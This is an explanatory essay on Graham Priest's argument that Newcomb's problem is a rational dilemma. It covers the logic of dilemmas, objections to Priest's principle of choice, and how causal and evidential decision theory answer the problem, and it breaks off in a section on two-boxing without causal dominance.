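# Graham Priest's argument that Newcomb's problem is a rational dilemma

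## Newcomb's problem and the idea of a rational dilemma

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. It describes a simple choice about money in which two respectable arguments lead to opposite answers. Most people who discuss it assume that one of the arguments is mistaken, but they disagree about which. Graham Priest, a philosopher and logician at the City University of New York, is the best-known defender of dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. In "Rational Dilemmas", published in *Analysis* in 2002, he argued that rationality requires both of the incompatible choices, so you break a requirement whichever you make.

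### The two boxes

You face two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast your choice. It has a superb record of predicting both your past choices and other people's choices in this situation. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. It also left the box empty if it expected you to choose at random, so tossing a coin will not help. You know all of this when you choose.

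| | The predictor foresaw one-boxing (million in the opaque box) | The predictor foresaw two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, invented the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it in 1963 and first published it in 1969, in his essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner presented it in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and so many readers wrote in that he asked Nozick to go through the letters. Nozick's comments make up most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) and include a plain statement of the two arguments.

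The argument for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record, which makes it almost certain that the predictor has foreseen your choice. You will therefore almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the opaque box. You would rather have the million, so you should take only the opaque box.

The argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the million is already either in the box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. If it is there, you get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is not, you get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both. This argument applies dominance, the rule that you should take an option if it does better than the other in every state of the world that your choice cannot affect. In the table, the two-boxer compares the figures within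 each column, while the one-boxer compares the two cells in which the predictor is right.

Neither argument is easily refuted. Many of Gardner's correspondents thought that two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor, but as Nozick pointed out, a two-boxer fully expects the opaque box to be empty and still thinks it best to take both. Others objected that dominance applies only where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of what you do, and here your choice is excellent evidence of what the box contains. Nozick had considered that restriction in 1969 and rejected it because of cases like that of a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that causes an early and painful death and also inclines its bearers towards scholarship; T did not carry it. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be a sign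 that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since the choice of a career cannot change who one's father was. He concluded that dominance holds wherever your act does not influence the state of the world, even if it is evidence of that state, and he thought that this covered Newcomb's problem as well. He also admitted that a parallel case cannot settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because whatever makes Newcomb's case harder might also make it different.

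People have never agreed on the answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick reported that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, yet people divide almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem for *Scientific American*, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Philosophers lean towards two boxes. In a 2020 survey, 39.0% preferred two boxes and 31.2% preferred one, according to Kris Yotam's wiki article *Newcomb's problem*. Newcomb himself would have taken one box. Wolpert and Benford (2010), the second of whom had worked with him, recall his reason: "why fight a God-like being?"

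Nozick thought both arguments powerful and took his task to be explaining why one of them is defective. Stephen Weiss, one of his correspondents, tried to avoid this task by suggesting that one-boxing maximises what you can expect to get, while two-boxing is the correct decision. Nozick replied that this does not explain why the correct decision is not the one that maximises expectation. Priest's proposal is bolder than Weiss's because it drops the assumption that either argument is defective.

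### What counts as a rational dilemma

A rational dilemma is a situation in which rationality, all things considered, requires each of two actions that cannot both be done. This follows the usual definition of a moral dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces a genuine dilemma when she ought to do each of two things, can do each, cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Newcomb's problem meets the conditions about ability because you can take the opaque box alone or take both boxes, but you can choose only one of these options. The dispute is over whether rationality requires each option, with neither requirement overriding the other.

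The standard moral comparison comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a Nazi doctor tells Sophie, a prisoner at Auschwitz, to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, both will die. She has a compelling duty to save each child, but she can save either one only by giving up the other. Neither duty overrides the other, because both come from the same precept and a precept cannot override itself.

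Opponents of moral dilemmas treat even Sophie's case as a tie. If two people are drowning and you can reach only one, few would say that you do wrong whichever you save; your duty is to save one or the other. On this account, Sophie's duty has the same either-or form. Even if that is right about Sophie, it doesn't help with Newcomb's problem. Her two options are equally bad, but neither argument about the boxes ranks the options equally. The one-boxer's argument puts one-boxing ahead by nearly a million dollars and the two-boxer's puts two-boxing ahead by a thousand, so "take whichever you like" contradicts both. To avoid a dilemma here, one has to find fault with at least one of the arguments.

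Ignorance can also look like a dilemma. Defenders and critics of rational dilemmas agree that an agent may be unable to tell which of two requirements prevails, even though one of them does. In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what the opaque box contains, and perhaps you don't know which argument is sound. But someone who sees the problem as a rational dilemma holds that you could know everything about what rationality requires of you and still face two conflicting requirements. The long disagreement over the boxes is therefore poor evidence for Priest's view, since we would also expect it if one of the arguments contained a subtle mistake.

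Some conflicts can be resolved because one obligation outweighs the other. If I have promised to meet you for lunch and see a child drowning on the way, I should save the child. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, a chapter on the norms of belief, distinguishes this from a case in which one consideration deprives another of its force. If you tell me that the train leaves at a certain time, I have a reason to hurry to the station, but I lose that reason when I learn that you are a compulsive liar. This matters here because committed two-boxers seldom regard the predictor's record as a real but weaker reason for one-boxing. They think it is no reason at all, because the money is already either in place or not.

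The same chapter adds that a conflict between two norms is not a dilemma if one merely derives from the other. George, a habitual promise-breaker, takes a nap when he believes he ought to be making a promised telephone call, but his watch is wrong and he calls exactly on time. He has not acted as a promise-keeper would, but he has kept his promise, and the norm of acting like a promise-keeper derives from the norm of keeping promises. Newcomb's problem similarly involves two standards, one for the kind of person it pays to be, which is someone who takes one box, and one for what it pays to do once the predictor has gone. If one of these standards derived from the other, their conflict would not be a dilemma.

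Some philosophers use "dilemma" more broadly. Hughes, in *Epistemic Dilemmas*, notes that David Christensen applies the term even where one of two conflicting norms of belief takes priority, and that the disagreement over such cases is partly verbal. Newcomb's problem calls for the strict sense, in which neither requirement takes priority. If the requirement to take two boxes overrode the requirement to take one, taking two would be the right choice, and Priest's position would differ from two-boxing only in terminology.

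A rational dilemma also differs from a badly posed question. Thirteen of Gardner's 148 readers thought the conditions of the problem were impossible or inconsistent, and Maitzen and Wilson (2003) raise a similar objection, based on a regress. If they are right, the story doesn't describe a choice, so there is nothing for rationality to require. Their view and Priest's are both called no-box views because they deny that the problem has a single right choice, but they are incompatible, since Priest's argument works only if the story makes sense.

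How people feel after a choice doesn't establish whether they faced a dilemma. Sophie will feel guilt whichever child she saves, and some philosophers infer that she does wrong either way. But guilt is fitting only if she has done wrong, which is the point at issue. Regret is fitting even when one has acted well. An army medic who must amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic regrets the pain but has done nothing wrong. So if a two-boxer opens an empty box and regrets missing the million, that regret is not evidence about whether two-boxing was irrational.

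### The logical case against dilemmas

It may seem that the very idea of a dilemma is contradictory. It isn't, at least not as it stands. The contradictory of "you ought to one-box" is "it is not the case that you ought to one-box", and a believer in the dilemma has not said that. To extract a contradiction one needs further principles about what "ought" means, and the best-known argument uses two of them:

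1. You ought to one-box.
2. You ought to two-box.
3. You cannot do both.
4. If you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.
5. If you ought to do something, you can do it.

The first, second and fourth lines imply that you ought to do both, but the third and fifth imply that it is not the case that you ought to do both. Philosophers call the fourth line the agglomeration principle and the fifth "ought implies can". Opponents of dilemmas usually regard both principles as conceptual truths and conclude that the first two lines cannot both be true.

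A defender of dilemmas can reject agglomeration, as Bernard Williams did in 1965, so that the two requirements never combine into a requirement to do the impossible. But this also rules out harmless everyday inferences. If I ought to lock the door and ought to turn off the gas, surely I ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's account of moral conflict but finds his remedy too crude, and proposes to let requirements combine only where "ought implies can" permits it. The requirements about the door and the gas still combine on this proposal, but the argument about the boxes stops at the fourth line.

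The other way out is to keep agglomeration and deny that "ought" implies "can", as E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg did for morality. On this view, you ought to do both, even though you can't. This is harder to accept if one thinks a theory of choice is meant to tell people what to do, since nobody can follow the instruction, but Williams's way out hardly serves that purpose better. It gives you two instructions, and you can follow either one only by disobeying the other.

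A second argument replaces agglomeration and "ought implies can" with two other assumptions. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought also to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. The second is that no act is both required and forbidden. Two-boxing necessarily involves not one-boxing, so if you ought to two-box, you ought not to one-box. But by hypothesis you also ought to one-box, which makes one-boxing both required and forbidden. The Stanford entry on moral dilemmas judges these assumptions more secure than agglomeration and "ought implies can", and finds it odd that most of the debate has centred on the first argument. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the first assumption. Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that without the second the logic of "ought" would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

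A consistent defence of rational dilemmas must therefore reject at least one principle in each argument, and it should have a reason for doing so that does not depend on the existence of dilemmas. Otherwise, opponents can use the same principles to reject dilemmas, and neither side gives the other a reason to change its view.

A dialetheist can also keep all the principles and accept the contradiction that you ought to do both and it is not the case that you ought to do both. In standard logic, a contradiction entails every sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) explains how dialetheists avoid this result by adopting a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not entail everything, so they can hold that some contradictions are true without holding that all are. Priest and Richard Routley coined the word "dialetheism" in 1981. In *Doubt Truth to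 be a Liar* (2006), which reuses material from "Rational Dilemmas", Priest lists the conflict of norms, especially legal norms, among the grounds he has offered for the view. The contradiction here concerns only what you ought to do, so a dialetheist need not suppose that you can leave the room having taken both boxes and also only one.

One can believe in rational dilemmas without accepting dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Williams's and Lemmon's ways of avoiding contradiction are open to people who reject that view, so rejecting it is not by itself an objection to Priest's claim that Newcomb's problem is a rational dilemma.

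Economists had already considered whether rationality allows dilemmas. In *On the Possibility of Rational Dilemmas* (*Economics and Philosophy*), Cubitt (1993) approaches the question through axioms. He says that an agent who cannot satisfy all the requirements of rationality faces a "feasibility dilemma", and he distinguishes this from the "numbers problem", which concerns how many options rationality may permit in a given decision. Feasibility dilemmas are possible under some of the conceptions of rationality he characterises but not under others. Anyone who claims to have found a dilemma in a particular case therefore has to say which principle of rational choice produces it and why we should accept that principle.

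## Priest's argument, and the objection to its principle of choice

Nozick's 1969 title refers to two principles of choice, one behind each argument about the boxes. Priest derives both requirements from a single principle, which makes it harder to accept one and reject the other. Priest (2006) restated the argument with smaller sums in *Odrzucanie*, a Polish-language paper on rejection and denial. The transparent box holds $10, and the opaque box holds either $100 or nothing. The predictor is infallible, and you want to get as much money as you can.

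### Two derivations from one principle

The principle of rational choice applies when you must choose between two options. Suppose you know that if you choose one you will get a certain sum of money, and that if you choose the other you will get a smaller sum. Then you ought, rationally, to choose the option with the larger sum. With Priest's symbols put into words, the argument runs as follows:

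1. You must choose between taking the opaque box alone and taking both boxes, and you cannot do both.
2. The principle of rational choice is true.
3. Call the sum now in the opaque box x. If you take the opaque box alone, you get x.
4. If you take both boxes, you get x + $10.
5. x + $10 is more than x.
6. So you ought to take both boxes (from 1 to 5).
7. If you take both boxes, the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so you get $10.
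8. If you take the opaque box alone, the predictor foresaw this and put $100 in it, so you get $100.
9. $100 is more than $10.
10. So you ought to take the opaque box alone (from 1, 2 and 7 to 9).
11. So you ought to do each of two things that you cannot both do (from 1, 6 and 10).

Priest stipulates that x, his name for the sum in the opaque box, is a rigid designator, a term that stands for the same thing in every situation we use it to describe. If the box is actually empty, x is zero even when we discuss what would have happened if the predictor had put $100 there. Without this stipulation, x might stand for one sum in line 3 and another in line 4, which would make the comparison in line 5 invalid.

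Priest thinks it matters little whether the predictor is infallible or just very good. With a very good predictor, you could conclude in lines 7 and 8 only that you will very probably get $10 or $100. The principle would then need an extra clause, because it compares sums of money, not chances of getting them. Lines 3 and 4 would still be certain, so a two-boxer could point to a difference in certainty between the derivations, which disappears if the predictor is infallible.

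Priest thinks anyone who accepts one of these derivations should accept both. He grants that one could instead reject both by denying that the principle applies here, but he finds this unattractive because so much of game theory depends on the principle.

Priest's other example has no predictor. You are in a room with two buttons. Button A gives you $10, and button B gives you nothing but gives $100 to the person in the next room. She has the same two buttons, and her button B gives $100 to you. In all the years you have known her, she has chosen as you did in situations like this. Whatever she does, you get $10 more by pressing A. But if you press A, so does she, and you get only $10, whereas if you press B, so does she, and you get $100. The principle again implies both that you ought to press A and that you ought to press B. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which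 each of two people does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The example helps Priest against anyone who objects to an infallible predictor, but it uses the same principle and the same kinds of conditional as the other example, so a fault in the principle or the conditionals would affect both.

### A $5 note and a $10 note

Whether the principle is true depends on what "if" means in it. Logicians define the material conditional "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

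Suppose a $5 note and a $10 note are on a table and you may take one of them. You have decided to take the $10 note, and you know that you will. You therefore know that "I take the $5 note" is false, which makes "if I take the $5 note, I get $1,000" true as a material conditional. You also know that if you take the $10 note, you get $10. Since $1,000 is more than $10, the principle implies that you ought to take the $5 note. But "if I take the $5 note, I get $5" is also true, so the principle also implies that you ought to take the $10 note. On this reading, you would face a rational dilemma whenever you knew what you were about to do.

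On the material reading, lines 3, 4, 7 and 8 of Priest's argument are true whichever choice you make. If you take both boxes, you get $10, and the lines about taking the opaque box alone are true because you don't take it alone. If you take the opaque box alone, you get $100, and the lines about taking both are true because you don't take both. So both derivations have true premises about the boxes, but the principle that turns those premises into requirements is useless.

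Priest discusses a version of this objection, in which someone who knows that she will take both boxes can derive that she would get $1,000 by taking one. He replies that ordinary indicative conditionals are not material conditionals. His counterexample is a circuit with two switches, both off, in which current flows only when both are on. If "if" were material, any conditional with a false antecedent would be true. Consider "if only switch 1 is on, current flows" and "if only switch 2 is on, current flows". Their antecedents can't both be true, so at least one of the conditionals would be true, but both are plainly false. This is a good reply, so we must test the argument with a more ordinary "if".

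### What you would get if you chose differently

One candidate is the subjunctive conditional, "if I were to take both, I would get…". There are two ways to work out such conditionals here. We can hold the contents of the box fixed, since nothing you do now can change them. Or we can suppose that if you had chosen differently, the predictor would have foreseen that instead. The results differ:

| What we suppose | You take only the opaque box | You take both boxes |
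|---|---|---|
| The contents stay as they are, and the opaque box is in fact empty | $0 | $10 |
| The contents stay as they are, and the opaque box in fact holds $100 | $100 | $110 |
| The prediction changes with your choice | $100 | $10 |

If the contents stay as they are, lines 3 and 4 are both true and you ought to take both boxes. But then line 8 is false if the box is empty, because you would get nothing by taking it alone, and line 7 is false if it holds $100, because you would get $110 by taking both.

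If the prediction changes with your choice, lines 7 and 8 are both true and you ought to take the opaque box alone. But then line 3 or line 4 is false. If you take both boxes, x is zero. Had you taken the opaque box alone, you would have got $100, not x. If you take the opaque box alone, x is $100. Had you taken both, you would have got $10, not x + $10. Priest himself raises this objection to his argument.

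No single subjunctive reading therefore supports both derivations. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014), a work of game theory, traces the whole disagreement over the boxes to this point. It holds that two-boxers assume the prediction is counterfactually independent of the choice, that one-boxers assume it is counterfactually dependent, and that both are rational given their assumptions. This view is more modest than Priest's, because the number of boxes you ought to take depends on which assumption you make, and nobody is required to take both one box and two.

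Priest answers that the objection shows only that one of the subjunctive conditionals is false, whereas his conditionals are indicative. The reason for using indicatives in the principle is that we seem to reason with them when we choose. For example, you might say, "If we don't leave now, we'll miss the bus," and then leave and catch it. What you said was indicative, and it was true even though you did leave. So the fact that you won't take at least one of your options does not force us to use the subjunctive.

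He also gives an example about the past. You don't know who won yesterday's Grand Final, but you know that if you read in a reliable newspaper that the Broncos won, they won. That conditional is acceptable even if the Broncos lost. Lines 7 and 8 are similar, since in them your choice serves as a sign of what the predictor did earlier.

*Two-boxing is irrational* gives Priest some support for relying on indicatives. It argues that someone who has decided to take both boxes can justify this over one-boxing only by an aim stated in the subjunctive, "getting more than I would if I were to one-box". She cannot justify it by an aim such as getting $100, because she expects to get $10. But the paper concludes that one-boxing is the only rational choice, and a defence of indicatives helps Priest only if indicatives also support two-boxing.

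### Whether one indicative reading supports both

All four conditionals may be true together. On a natural reading, an indicative conditional holds when the second part follows from the first together with what you know about the situation. You know that x is in the opaque box, so if you take that box alone you get x, and if you take both you get x + $10. You also know that the predictor is infallible, so if you take the opaque box alone you get $100, and if you take both you get $10. None of these conditionals is merely material, because "if I take the opaque box alone, I get $1,000" does not follow from anything you know.

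Together, they imply a different value of x for each choice. If you take only the opaque box, you get x and you get $100, so x is $100. If you take both, you get x + $10 and you get $10, so x is zero. Line 5 is still true, since any sum plus $10 is more than that sum. But it no longer shows which option brings more money, because the x in "you get x" is $100, supposing you take one box, while the x in "you get x + $10" is zero, supposing you take both. Making x a rigid designator does not help, because you don't know which sum it designates, and each supposition implies a different one.

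A change to the story shows that this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose there is no predictor, and an assistant waits until you have chosen, then puts $100 in the opaque box if you chose it alone and nothing if you chose both. Let x be the sum the box will in fact contain. If you take the opaque box alone, you get x, and if you take both, you get x + $10. The principle implies that you ought to take both. Yet even a committed two-boxer would take the opaque box alone, because here the choice determines what goes into it. If the principle allows us to use x in this way, it is false.

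Nicholas Rescher made a similar claim, which met a similar difficulty. He held that the standard calculation of expected value gives contradictory recommendations in Newcomb's problem and in his own Dr. Psycho puzzle. Clark and Shackel, in *The Dr. Psycho Paradox and Newcomb's Problem*, reply that Rescher treats his premises about probability as independent when, from a Bayesian point of view, they are inconsistent. Priest's four conditionals are consistent, so this criticism does not apply to his argument. But he too needs two descriptions of the same outcomes, and he needs his principle of choice to apply to both.

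### Yi's objection

Byeong-Uk Yi replied to Priest in "Newcomb's Paradox and Priest's Principle of Rational Choice" (*Analysis*, 2003), and Priest also reports an objection that Yi sent him by letter. Yi pointed out that Priest had not specified whether the chooser knows what is in the opaque box. If the walls of that box were transparent, Yi argued, the conclusion that you ought to take it alone would be badly motivated.

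The objection is easiest to see when you can see $10 in one box and nothing in the other, because line 10 still implies that you ought to leave the $10 behind. Priest accepts this. He replies that even if you can see that the box is empty, it remains true that if you take it alone there will be $100 in it, because this follows from what you know about the predictor. He adds *per impossibile*, meaning that the supposition is impossible. He says that you know you won't take the empty box alone, but you still ought to.

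This keeps the argument intact but creates considerable difficulties. If you take only the box you can see is empty, you get nothing, because it is empty, and you also get $100, because the predictor is infallible. Priest can accept both conditionals without accepting that a box could be both empty and full, since an impossible supposition may have incompatible consequences. But it is hard to see why the consequences of an impossible supposition should guide a choice. Line 1 also becomes doubtful, because it requires a real choice between the two options, and what you can see and know now rules one of them out.

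Yi's example shows that Priest's indicative conditionals can hold for a reason unrelated to what taking the box would bring you. In that respect they resemble the material conditional about the $5 note, although they don't hold for any sum you like. The example does not directly refute the original argument, because in Newcomb's problem you can't see into the opaque box and neither option conflicts with what you know.

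### The best answer open to Priest

Priest's best answer is to restrict the principle so that x can refer only to a sum that your choice cannot affect. His wording suggests this, since he speaks of what is in the box *now*. The restriction excludes the case of the assistant who fills the box afterwards, because your choice affects x in that case. It doesn't block either derivation in Newcomb's problem, because the opaque box is already filled and lines 7 to 9 mention only definite sums, $10 and $100.

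A two-boxer would accept that restriction because she thinks only what you can affect should count in a choice. But she then has the same reason to refuse to act on lines 7 and 8, since taking the opaque box alone does not put the $100 there. A one-boxer who thinks your choice matters as evidence would instead want to exclude any sum whose size your choice gives you evidence about. That would exclude x and block the derivation of two-boxing. Priest needs a principle on which influence matters when we name the sums but not when we connect them with the options. Such a principle is not contradictory, but it is no longer one that both sides already accept.

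Giving up the unrestricted principle also does little damage to game theory. We could limit the principle to cases in which the indicative and subjunctive conditionals agree. They agree about the two notes on the table, where you will get $10 if you take the $10 note and would get $10 if you were to take it. They disagree about Newcomb's boxes, so the limited principle doesn't tell you what to do there, but it also doesn't impose conflicting requirements on you.

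Each of Priest's conclusions can also be defended without his principle. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the causal dominance principle, on which the standard argument for two-boxing relies, and offer counterexamples to it. They still recommend taking both boxes, using a principle that links rational choice to guidance and to maximising actual value. So a fault in Priest's principle does not show that you ought not to take two boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* likewise defends one-boxing without his principle. Priest could appeal to two such principles and hold that both are binding, but he would then have to explain why neither overrides the other. His single principle was supposed to make that explanation unnecessary.

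### Dilemmas about what to believe

The 2006 paper also gives examples about acceptance and rejection that do not depend on the principle of rational choice. In Priest's sense, accepting a claim means believing it, and rejecting it means refusing to believe it, which is stronger than having no opinion. He considers two rules: you ought to accept a claim if you have good evidence that it is true, and you ought to reject a claim if you have good evidence that it is untrue.

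The reasoning of the liar paradox seems to show that the sentence "This sentence is not true" is both true and untrue. If that reasoning is good evidence, you ought to accept the sentence and also ought to reject it, but you cannot do both. A dialetheist can avoid this dilemma by weakening the rule about rejection so that it does not apply when there is equally good evidence that the claim is true. Priest thinks they are also free to keep the stronger rule and accept the dilemma.

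Another example uses only the rule about acceptance. It concerns the claim "It is irrational to believe this claim". If you believe it, you believe something while also believing that it is irrational to do so, and that is irrational. So you ought not to believe it. But this reasoning shows that the claim is true, so you ought to believe it. Priest notes that a dialetheist, unlike a classical logician, can escape the problem by saying that believing the claim may be both irrational and rational.

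These examples rely on sentences that refer to themselves, which might suggest that rational dilemmas arise only from such sentences. Priest therefore turns to Newcomb's problem and the two buttons, which involve no self-reference. Christensen (2021), in *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas*, mentions Priest's treatment of Newcomb's problem alongside work on the proposition "I reject this proposition", but sets both aside in favour of cases that do not seem paradoxical. Priest returned to the subject in "Rational Dilemmas and their Place in the Bigger Picture", the first chapter of the same volume, which is dated 2022 but appeared in 2021.

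The work on rejection also led Priest to withdraw an earlier argument. In his book *In Contradiction*, he had argued that nobody could rationally both accept and reject the same claim, because an ideally rational person would do whatever it is rational to do, and even she could not do both. By 2006 he thought this argument might be mistaken, because it may be impossible for anyone to meet every demand of rationality.

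## How causal, evidential and functional decision theory answer

Priest's principle compares sums of money that you know you will get. If the predictor sometimes errs, you don't know what you will get, so decision theories compare expected values instead. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all do this, but they use different probabilities. Suppose that the boxes hold Newcomb's original sums, that every extra dollar is worth the same to you, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

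### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Spencer and Wells write its rule as a sum over the possible outcomes O:

value of act A = Σ C(O | A) × V(O)

Here C(O | A) is your credence, or degree of belief, in outcome O on the supposition that you do A, and V(O) is the value of O. For the boxes, this gives:

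- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If the predictor's accuracy is r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × r and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × r. One-boxing is therefore worth more if r is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

EDT supports Priest's argument for one-boxing and rejects his argument for two-boxing. An evidentialist agrees that x, the sum in the opaque box, is less than x plus the visible money, but replies that the amount you should expect x to be depends on your choice. If you take only the opaque box, you should expect it to contain $990,000. If you take both, you should expect it to contain $10,000, which with the visible $1,000 makes $11,000.

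The usual objection to EDT uses a medical case with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a lesion that makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. According to EDT, you shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, even though giving it up can't remove the lesion.

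Some evidentialists answer that you would notice your craving for a cigarette, and that your choice would then give you no further evidence about the lesion. But a similar answer threatens the evidential case for one-boxing. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow reports José Luis Bermúdez's view that in realistic cases you could gather the available information about the prediction before choosing. Your choice would then give you no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

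### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose expected effects are best. Gallow gives the rule as a sum over states of the world S that your act cannot influence:

value of act A = Σ Pr(S) × V(S and A)

The probability of each state is the one you have before supposing that you do anything in particular. Let p be your credence that the million is in the box. Since neither choice can change the contents, p is the same for both:

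- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In causal decision theory, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the opaque box is full. Someone should therefore take both boxes whether they are almost certain that the opaque box is full or almost certain that it is empty.

CDT rejects the half of Priest's argument that concludes in favor of one-boxing. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis distinguishes one-boxers from two-boxers by the kind of conditional that convinces them, and Priest's argument uses both kinds. One-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". Two-boxers like Lewis are convinced by subjunctive ones, which say that leaving the transparent box behind would cost them a thousand dollars. A causalist can accept Priest's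 indicative conditionals about the prediction as true and still deny that they bear on what to do. She also doesn't need his indicative argument for two-boxing, because the subjunctive version gives her the same conclusion.

CDT may recommend one box or two, depending on how the predictor works. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) describes predictors that could exist today and that use statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. They would be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but Neal argues that it is rational to take both. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the original person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the opaque box to be full or empty, so CDT recommends taking one box.

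If Neal is right, the predictor's accuracy matters far more than Priest supposes, because CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect. Neal's conclusion depends on two disputable assumptions, that only a simulation could predict so well and that a simulated chooser would be conscious. For predictors that are good but not nearly perfect, CDT and EDT still disagree, and Neal sides with CDT.

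### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They point out that if people faced the boxes every month, one-boxers would nearly always collect a million dollars and two-boxers a thousand.

Answering that the rational choice is the one with the higher expected return would beg the question, since EDT tells you to maximise expected return in this sense. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells therefore treats the taunt as an inference to the best explanation, which is that one-boxers end up richer because they choose rationally.

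Wells rejects that explanation using a variant of the story. An observer fills the opaque box if you have blue eyes and leaves it empty if you don't, and it happens that blue-eyed people tend to take one box while everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each of them gives up $1,000 for nothing. Similarly, if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan, the one-boxers are rich because their brains have some property that the predictor rewards. The predictor gives the two kinds of chooser different opportunities, so their winnings don't show who chose well. Lewis had made the same reply on behalf of two-boxers, saying that when they chose, "there were no millions to be had".

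Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, stages the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, who gradually work out what each regards as a fair comparison. Imagine a long series of such choices in which the box is full as often as a person of each kind should expect. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average winnings are:

| | The box is full 99% of the time, as a one-boxer should expect | The box is full 1% of the time, as a two-boxer should expect |
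|---|---|---|
| Taking only the opaque box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Taking both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The one-boxer and the two-boxer agree on every number in the table but disagree about which ones to compare. The one-boxer compares her own $990,000 with the two-boxer's $11,000, which she thinks is fair because they had the same options and the same evidence. The two-boxer insists on comparing figures within a column, so that both people find the box full equally often, and two-boxing is then always $1,000 ahead.

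The two-boxer's standard also has a problem in another of Gallow's games, where you must open one of two doors and the predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects you to leave shut. Whichever door you open, you should expect that the other would have paid more, so both choices fail the two-boxer's comparison. Gallow's two-boxer eventually abandons this comparison for a new version of CDT, on which the mark of rationality is how much wealth you create in the long run, not how much you end up with.

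Philosophers also dispute the claim that two-boxers never had an opportunity to win more. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts willingly, unaware that a bystander would have made her do the same thing if she had wavered. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who accepts the usual view that the bystander deprives her of the opportunity to do otherwise cannot use this defence of two-boxing.

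Wells turns the taunt against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, though paying gains you nothing. A predictor foresees whether you will pay and then sets a light, using a rule that depends on both the prediction and the contents of the box. You may look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking. Under this rule, once an evidentialist has seen the light, paying $3,000 will be better news than not paying, whether the light is on or off. She knows this in advance, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and loses $1,000 a round on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a round on average. Since a fair coin determines what is in the box, the evidentialist can't blame her losses on unequal opportunities.

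This is a good argument against EDT as a general theory, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is wrong in Newcomb's problem, where the opportunities do differ. Lewis thought the original taunt ended in a standoff. He asked whether one-boxers must admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich, and found that they need not. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million for anyone who makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. The announcement makes that choice excellent news, so it is now rational by that standard, which contradicts the supposition that it is irrational. By her own standard, a one-boxer can never knowingly face a predictor who rewards irrationality, so she can consistently keep treating wealth as a sign of good choices.

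### Two-boxing without causal dominance

Spencer and Wells illustrate their objection to the causal dominance principle with two buttons, one white and one black. One button pays $100 and the other pays nothing. A predictor has tried to attach the $100 to the button you won't press. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

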